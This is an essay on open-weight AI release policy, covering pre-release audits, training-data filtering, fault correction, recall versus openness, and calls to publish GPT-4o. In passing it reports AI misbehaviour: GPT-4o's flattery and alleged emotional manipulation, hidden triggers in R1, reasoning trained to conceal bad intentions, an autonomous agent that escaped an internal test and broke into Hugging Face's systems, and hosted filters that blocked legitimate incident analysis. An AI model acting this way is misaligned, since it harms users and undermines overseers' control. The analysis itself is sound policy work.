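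Some faults are easier to find with access to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists full-access audits and filtering of training data among the most important measures, though it describes its ratings as the best guesses of the institute's technical staff. It argues for full-access audits because auditors who can only send questions to a model cannot assess what people might turn it into.

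That argument concerns misuse, but full access also helps auditors examine character. Before release, they could search for topics the model avoids, as Rager and colleagues did with R1, or use the assistant axis to check for drift during a long conversation. To limit the risk of a leak, the developer can have auditors work on its own computers.

Testing after harmless fine-tuning receives less attention than testing after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote that its tests should "ideally reflect the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model", but all the fine-tuning it reported simulated attackers. Tse and colleagues warn about the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, yet the tests they describe mainly measure how much harm an attacker could do and how much danger the model adds beyond what is already available.

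A developer could test for ordinary changes by fine-tuning its new model in ways similar to the most downloaded derivatives of its previous one, for example for customer service, programming, role-play and another language. It could then compare each fine-tuned or quantised copy with the original. A large developer could afford a dozen such experiments, and they might represent much of the model's actual use, since a small share of derivatives accounts for most downloads.

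### Why a good character is hard to make permanent

Even a model that passes all these tests may lose its good character when someone fine-tunes it for a purpose the developer did not test. Developers would therefore like to build a character that survives fine-tuning. Researchers have made real progress on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, but the method may not work for character.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that never learns about biological threats is harder to make dangerous later. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on these threats, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their strictest filter deleted every match, about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. A more selective version used a classifier on the final part of the training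 data to keep matching documents that were harmless. The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but had much less knowledge of biological threats. The team tried to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

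The models were small and answered mainly multiple-choice questions, and they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. How well filtering works also seems to depend on how developers do it, since Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss. Still, the experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep knowledge of a technical subject out of a model through a considerable amount of later training.

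The results are worse for propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Two other teams removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from their training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models from one of those teams to behave badly, the filtered models did not consistently resist better than the unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field can produce a durable safeguard, but that filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. Their paper and O'Brien's share several authors, including both lead authors, so the conclusion is not independent confirmation.

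O'Brien and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so removing that part leaves a gap that is hard to fill. But a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to agree with a harmful request, and it may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

If this is right, filtering is a poor way to prevent flattery. People flatter each other in novels, emails and product reviews, so a developer could hardly remove every example, and a model that had never seen flattery might not recognise it. Flattery is also cheap to teach. O'Brien and colleagues say the biological-threat dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but anyone can write flattering answers or have a chatbot write them.

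Itzhak and colleagues' work on cognitive biases suggests that pretraining can still have a lasting effect on character. But to use that effect, a developer would need to know which training text produces the dispositions it wants, and deleting unpleasant text has not been a reliable way to get them.

For now, developers have to teach good character mostly through fine-tuning and expect later training to weaken it. They have one advantage over those trying to suppress dangerous knowledge, because most people who fine-tune a model for customer service don't want to make it dishonest. Its candour is therefore weakened by accident more often than on purpose. Developers could help by publishing the examples they used to teach candour, sorted by subject, for others to mix into their own training data. The results of Bakman and colleagues suggest that general safety examples would not be enough.

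### Preparing for faults that the tests miss

A fault may still surface after publication, so the developer should decide beforehand how people will identify the affected versions, report problems and get a correction.

The simplest measure is to give each version a permanent label and publish a hash of its files, so that people can check which version they have. To avoid the confusion that Ollama caused with its R1 label, a developer could add a second label that always points to the latest version. Users who chose the second label would be agreeing in advance to receive corrections when they next downloaded the model.

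The developer also needs a public channel for reporting faults. Each report should include the version, the system prompt, the settings and the conversation, because a trait may appear only in some combinations of these. A public list of confirmed faults would help users recognise a pattern that looks like an accident in a single conversation. People who report conversations about their mental health should be able to do so privately.

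The developer should also collect contact details for commercial hosts before release and send them an advisory as soon as it confirms a fault. The advisory should name the affected versions and include the test conversations. If the model follows its system prompt reliably, the advisory could also suggest temporary instructions to add there. In one OpenAI test, gpt-oss-120b obeyed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. Such lapses are a reason to test how reliably a model follows its system prompt before publishing the weights, even if its character seems good.

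The developer should commit to maintaining a successor for a stated period. The successor will be easier to adopt if it keeps the same size, file format and licence and changes little except to correct the fault, because businesses will have less to retest. The developer should also say which of its own derivatives it will correct.

OpenAI also avoided training the gpt-oss models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions. Companies that run gpt-oss can therefore monitor its reasoning for signs of trouble, although OpenAI advises them not to show the reasoning to users unfiltered.

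### What existing guidance recommends

| Guidance | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Filter training data, allow full-access audits and release in stages | Stop downloads and offer a safer replacement |
| Tse and colleagues | Sort models into three risk zones, with staged or restricted release for the middle zone | Monitor public derivatives, share warnings and work with download sites |
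| Özcan and colleagues | Make models more open only as developers demonstrate that they are safe | Develop better ways to trace models |

The three agree on staged release. Özcan and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers access to the riskiest models, much as medical databases do with patient records, or letting people experiment in a closed environment without downloading the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, which helped write their framework, released GLM-5.3. The company first gave the model to selected security partners, then offered hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It staged the release because the model could help attackers as well as defenders. The framework does not include any findings from the trial about the model's character.

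The guidance is weaker on what to do after release. The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to recommending a maintained successor when it says developers can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer one. Tse and colleagues recommend shared systems for early warning and incident response, and suggest using abuse of similar hosted models as a clue to how people may be misusing downloaded ones. Hosted models could also help reveal faults in character, since an open model trained in a similar way may have the same faults. But Tse and colleagues do not mention version labels or a corrected successor in their section on measures after release.

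A more basic problem is that Tse and colleagues and Özcan and colleagues both reserve the strictest treatment for the most capable models. That makes sense for dangerous knowledge but not for character. Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely discouraged self-harm in the study by Moore and colleagues, is small enough to run on a good home computer. Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for models well below the frontier, but a developer planning a companionship app would have good reason to test a small model more thoroughly.

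The Trump administration's voluntary safety review may not cover open-weight models. In an August opinion piece, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote that the review "apparently" left them out. He attributed this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. Little about the programme was public, so the exclusion is reported but not confirmed.

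MacCarthy wants the review to cover open models. One objection is that testing their safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The objection has some force for his examples, which involve cyberattacks and biological weapons, because attackers will try to remove any protection they find. It is much weaker for character, because most people who download a model that is honest and careful with vulnerable users have no reason to change those traits.

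## Does the loss of recall argue against publishing?

A hosted trial lets a developer catch some character flaws while it can still correct every copy, but it also keeps the weights from people who could be using them. The case for accepting that cost has four premises:

1. A developer cannot undo publication.
2. Some character flaws surface only after release.
3. Once the weights are public, those flaws go on doing harm that a correction would have prevented.
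4. Delay or hosted access would reduce that harm by more than it costs.

If all four are true of a model, its developer should delay publishing it. The delay might last a few months or be permanent. Whether any government should enforce it is a separate question.

### Late discovery and outside scrutiny

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the large open-source software project Drupal, places himself "firmly in the open-weights camp" but still calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release.

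The flattering GPT-4o update supports the second premise, but publishing a model can itself reveal flaws. In July 2026 a group of 25 technology companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in an open letter that openness lets many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that wider scrutiny of digital technologies has often revealed problems their developers missed, especially when it included the people most exposed to harm.

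Outsiders did much of this work on DeepSeek's R1 without the company's help. But finding a flaw does not get a fix to users, and few people seem to have switched to Perplexity's repaired version.

Hosting also lets a developer see problems that outside researchers cannot. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and conversation logs that developers of closed models collect. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery, with hundreds of millions of people using the service. Public weights are probably better for finding faults that researchers have to search for, such as R1's hidden triggers, and a hosted service is probably better for finding faults that show up in everyday use. A developer can get some of both benefits by giving outside auditors access to the weights during a hosted trial, although it might not think to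 invite the people who would have found the problem.

### How much harm one more flawed model adds

Even if nobody can recall a flawed model after it is published, it may add little to the harm that existing models already do. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that open models create beyond that of closed models and older technologies. Their method for assessing it has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties.

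They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable for fake sexual images, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person.

In *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, Dellinger (2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI said he "might be fine" with open weights at the level of marginal risk that Moonshot's Kimi K3 presents. In the same post, Ball called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable".

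Applied to character, the objection is that anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3, which encouraged delusions in Tim Hua's test, so another flattering model hardly matters. This is less convincing for character than for crime. A criminal looks for the most useful model available, so a new one adds risk only if it is better for the purpose than what he already has. Few people look for the model that will flatter them most. They use one that is popular, cheap or built into an app, and what matters is which model they would have used instead:

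added harm = N × (h_new − h_old)

N is the number of people using the new model, h_new is the average harm it does to each of them, and h_old is the average harm the alternative would have done to each of them. The result can be negative. In the study by Moore and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions far less often than the hosted Grok 4.20, so someone who switched from Grok to Qwen might be better off in that respect. But Qwen discouraged self-harm much less often, so the switch could be worse for someone else.

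Comparing a new model with existing ones also becomes an easier test to pass as flawed models accumulate. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against "a moving target" when it compared the model's dangers with those of models already available. If each developer may release a model slightly worse than the last, no developer is ever responsible for more than a small part of the harm.

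Kapoor and colleagues designed their method to assess intentional misuse. They acknowledge that it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks, account for the downsides of not releasing, or cover "unknown unknowns". These unknowns include any trigger for bad behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### A comparison with invented numbers

The fourth premise compares two costs, and a simple example shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a late-surfacing flaw that does 10 units of harm a month. If the model stays hosted, the developer corrects the flaw after one month, and the expected harm is:

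0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2 units

If the weights are public, the flaw also surfaces after a month, but 37% of use continues uncorrected, as in the earlier example of residual use. Over 23 further months the expected harm is:

0.2 × (10 + 0.37 × 10 × 23) ≈ 19 units

Now suppose the developer runs a three-month hosted trial before publishing, and the trial catches half of such flaws. There is then a 10% chance of a flaw that the developer corrects after a month, and a 10% chance of one that goes out with the weights and does about 95 units of harm:

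0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 95 ≈ 10.5 units

The trial avoids about 8.5 units but gives up three months of openness, so it is worthwhile if openness is worth less than about 2.8 units a month. Never publishing would avoid another 8.5 units but give up two years of openness, which is worthwhile only if openness is worth less than about 0.35 units a month. Between those two values, the best choice is to run the trial and then publish, so a staged release is much easier to defend than a permanent refusal.

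The figure of 8.5 slightly overstates the case for the trial, because it leaves out the harm that a missed flaw does to the people taking part. If the trial has as many users as the published model would, this harm adds 3 units and lowers the limit to 5.5. A smaller trial would do less harm but would probably catch fewer flaws.

The harm that the trial avoids is the product of five numbers:

share of flaws caught × chance of a flaw × harm per month × residual use × further months of use

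Halving any one of them halves the result. The assumption that matters most is therefore the one that could be furthest from the truth.

| Assumption changed | Original value | New value | Harm avoided by the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8.5 |
| Residual use | 37% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Chance of a late flaw | 20% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Further months of use | 23 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Share of flaws the trial catches | 50% | 10% | 1.7 |
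| Added harm per month | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |

The harm per month is probably the least certain of these, and it should include only harm that the model adds. Studies such as Moore and colleagues' measure how often models reply badly in selected conversations, but not how many people a model hurts or how many of them another model would have hurt anyway. The value of openness is just as hard to estimate, and it has to be in the same units as the harm.

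The trial also may not catch flaws reliably. Three months of hosting would probably reveal widespread flattery, but R1's tendency to write insecure code, if real, went unreported for about eight months.

The example also assumes that people find a flaw equally fast in both kinds of model. If secrecy meant that a hosted model's flaw took nine and a half months to find instead of one, the expected harm would be 19 units, the same as for the open model. The benefit of outside scrutiny would then cancel the benefit of recall.

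### Are character flaws serious enough?

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with existing tools, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparably systemic. He excludes "ordinary product failure, fraud, or abuse", so a chatbot that flatters people would not come close to meeting the standard. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met it.

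The guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that restrictions should be a last resort, supported by evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. It warns that keeping open models behind the best closed ones would produce "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology from a few companies.

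These are good objections to a legal ban. Blocking one flattering model would do little while people could download similar ones from another country, and a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition. The objections apply less to a developer's decision to test its own model for three months. Buytaert's two-part test applies only to governments that block releases, and he wants developers to answer for their testing and release decisions. AI Frontiers would even accept a law requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release and document their decision to publish.

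The essay criticises companies that choose to keep their best models closed. A hosted trial raises a milder version of the same problem, because if every developer ran one, people who rely on open weights would always be at least three months behind.

Not all character flaws are mild. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese article from October 2026, reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and that seven more lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. These are allegations, but a flaw can be very serious for a few people without being a catastrophe in Buytaert's sense.

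A demand for specific evidence is also hard to apply to flaws that surface late, because the developer has no evidence of a particular flaw when it decides whether to publish. It can only look at how often earlier models turned out to have such flaws. That record is too limited to justify a ban, but it would be odd to ignore it when planning a release.

### A recall channel is also a power over users

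OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o through the same channel that had delivered it a few days earlier. If private copies of the previous version had existed, anyone running one would not have needed the rollback. A developer could also use the channel to deliberately make a candid model more flattering to keep customers, and users could not refuse the change.

The invented comparison leaves this out because it counts only one chance of a flaw in the hosted model. If each new version carried the same 20% risk and the developer always took a month to correct a flaw, nine or ten versions over two years would raise the hosted model's expected harm to the open model's 19 units.

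Users have also objected to changes that OpenAI considered improvements. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT and switched conversations begun with them to the nearest GPT-5 model. Willison called the loss of GPT-4o the biggest complaint about the launch. OpenAI soon restored it for paying users. In late September, according to ITHome, users who had chosen GPT-4o found a different model answering when conversations turned emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. It may well have protected some people in distress, but it also overrode their choice of model.

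In *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had built an app with permanent memory complains that users have no "right to continuity". Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally that developers of closed models decide alone what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who build on open models can choose differently.

Governments can also use the power to recall a model. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) cites the suspension of Anthropic's models as proof that decisions made outside Europe can give or take away access to the most capable AI.

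### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July 2026 Hugging Face urgently needed an AI model to investigate a break-in, but it could not use the hosted models it tried first. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its own models, which had escaped from an internal test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands. The hosted models' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

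Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. With AI it finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and the stolen credentials mentioned in the log never left its systems. By 21 July, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations wider access, but by then Hugging Face had already done the analysis.

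Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. An analyst quoted by CNA likewise wanted AI companies to control access more precisely instead of removing their safeguards.

The problem here was a filter, so the episode is weak evidence about recalling a character. It does show a concrete disadvantage of delaying a release. Z.AI had launched GLM-5.2 only in June. If the company had begun a three-month hosted trial then, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, and nobody knows how much worse that would have been.

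### Should OpenAI publish GPT-4o?

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from 1 February, called this figure misleading because ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 models and free users could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would probably be hundreds of thousands of people.

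Several groups have since asked OpenAI to publish the weights.

| Who asked | When | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| *Save GPT-4o* petition | February 2026 | Weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence |
| Jacqui Damore's petition | Begun August 2025, later revised | Weights under an open licence, to run and "patch locally" |
| opensource4o coalition, led by an Austrian digital rights group | July 2026 | Weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, or at least a promise not to delete them |
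| BlueBeba, a user on X | October 2026 | A policy of publishing retired models' weights, without training data or methods |

ITHome describes the coalition's statement and BlueBeba's proposal, and reports that OpenAI has not replied. OpenAI did explain why it retired GPT-4o. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* quotes the company as saying that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use.

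*Open Source GPT-4o*, Damore's petition, collects accounts from people who say the model helped them through panic, depression and grief, and argues that it worked as assistive technology for neurodivergent users. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o first disappeared. A third described it as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*. People who post about a lost model are not typical users, and nobody has checked the petition's accounts, but there is little reason to doubt the attachment.

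The argument for waiting hardly applies to GPT-4o. The model was in ChatGPT for most of the time from May 2024 to February 2026, far longer than any planned trial, and another three months would teach OpenAI little. Its best-known flaw has already surfaced, so the remaining choice is whether to make a model with that flaw permanently available to people who want it.

The coalition helps its case by choosing the March 2025 model, which predates the April update. Publishing that version would avoid the worst of the flattery, though probably not all of it, since GPT-4o remained more sycophantic than GPT-5 even after the rollback. The coalition also points out that OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risks low for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy in its 2024 safety report, but those ratings don't cover how the model treats a lonely or deluded person.

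Adults who know about the flaw and still want the model have a reasonable claim to it. Withholding it may not protect them, since Damore's petition promises guides to recreating GPT-4o's manner on other open models, including DeepSeek's. But a licence such as Apache 2.0 would also let any company put GPT-4o into a companionship app, whose customers might never learn which model they were talking to. A non-commercial licence would deter reputable companies but have less effect on anonymous ones.

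Most people who have signed a petition about GPT-4o want the service back. By October, according to ITHome, 23,930 people had signed one asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, compared with 472 for *Save GPT-4o*. OpenAI could meet much of that demand by hosting the model, with a clear warning, for adults who ask for it, and it could still intervene if someone came to harm. It already sells developers access to some GPT-4o versions, which makes it harder to argue that the model is too dangerous to host. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026.

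Hosting would not satisfy people who no longer trust OpenAI, which restored GPT-4o once and removed it again six months later. Their case for releasing the weights is strongest if OpenAI refuses to offer any lasting access. The coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete the weights, is easier to grant. Anthropic has promised this for all its publicly released models, for as long as the company exists. Deleting the only copy of a model is as irreversible as publishing it, while keeping the file would let OpenAI change its mind.
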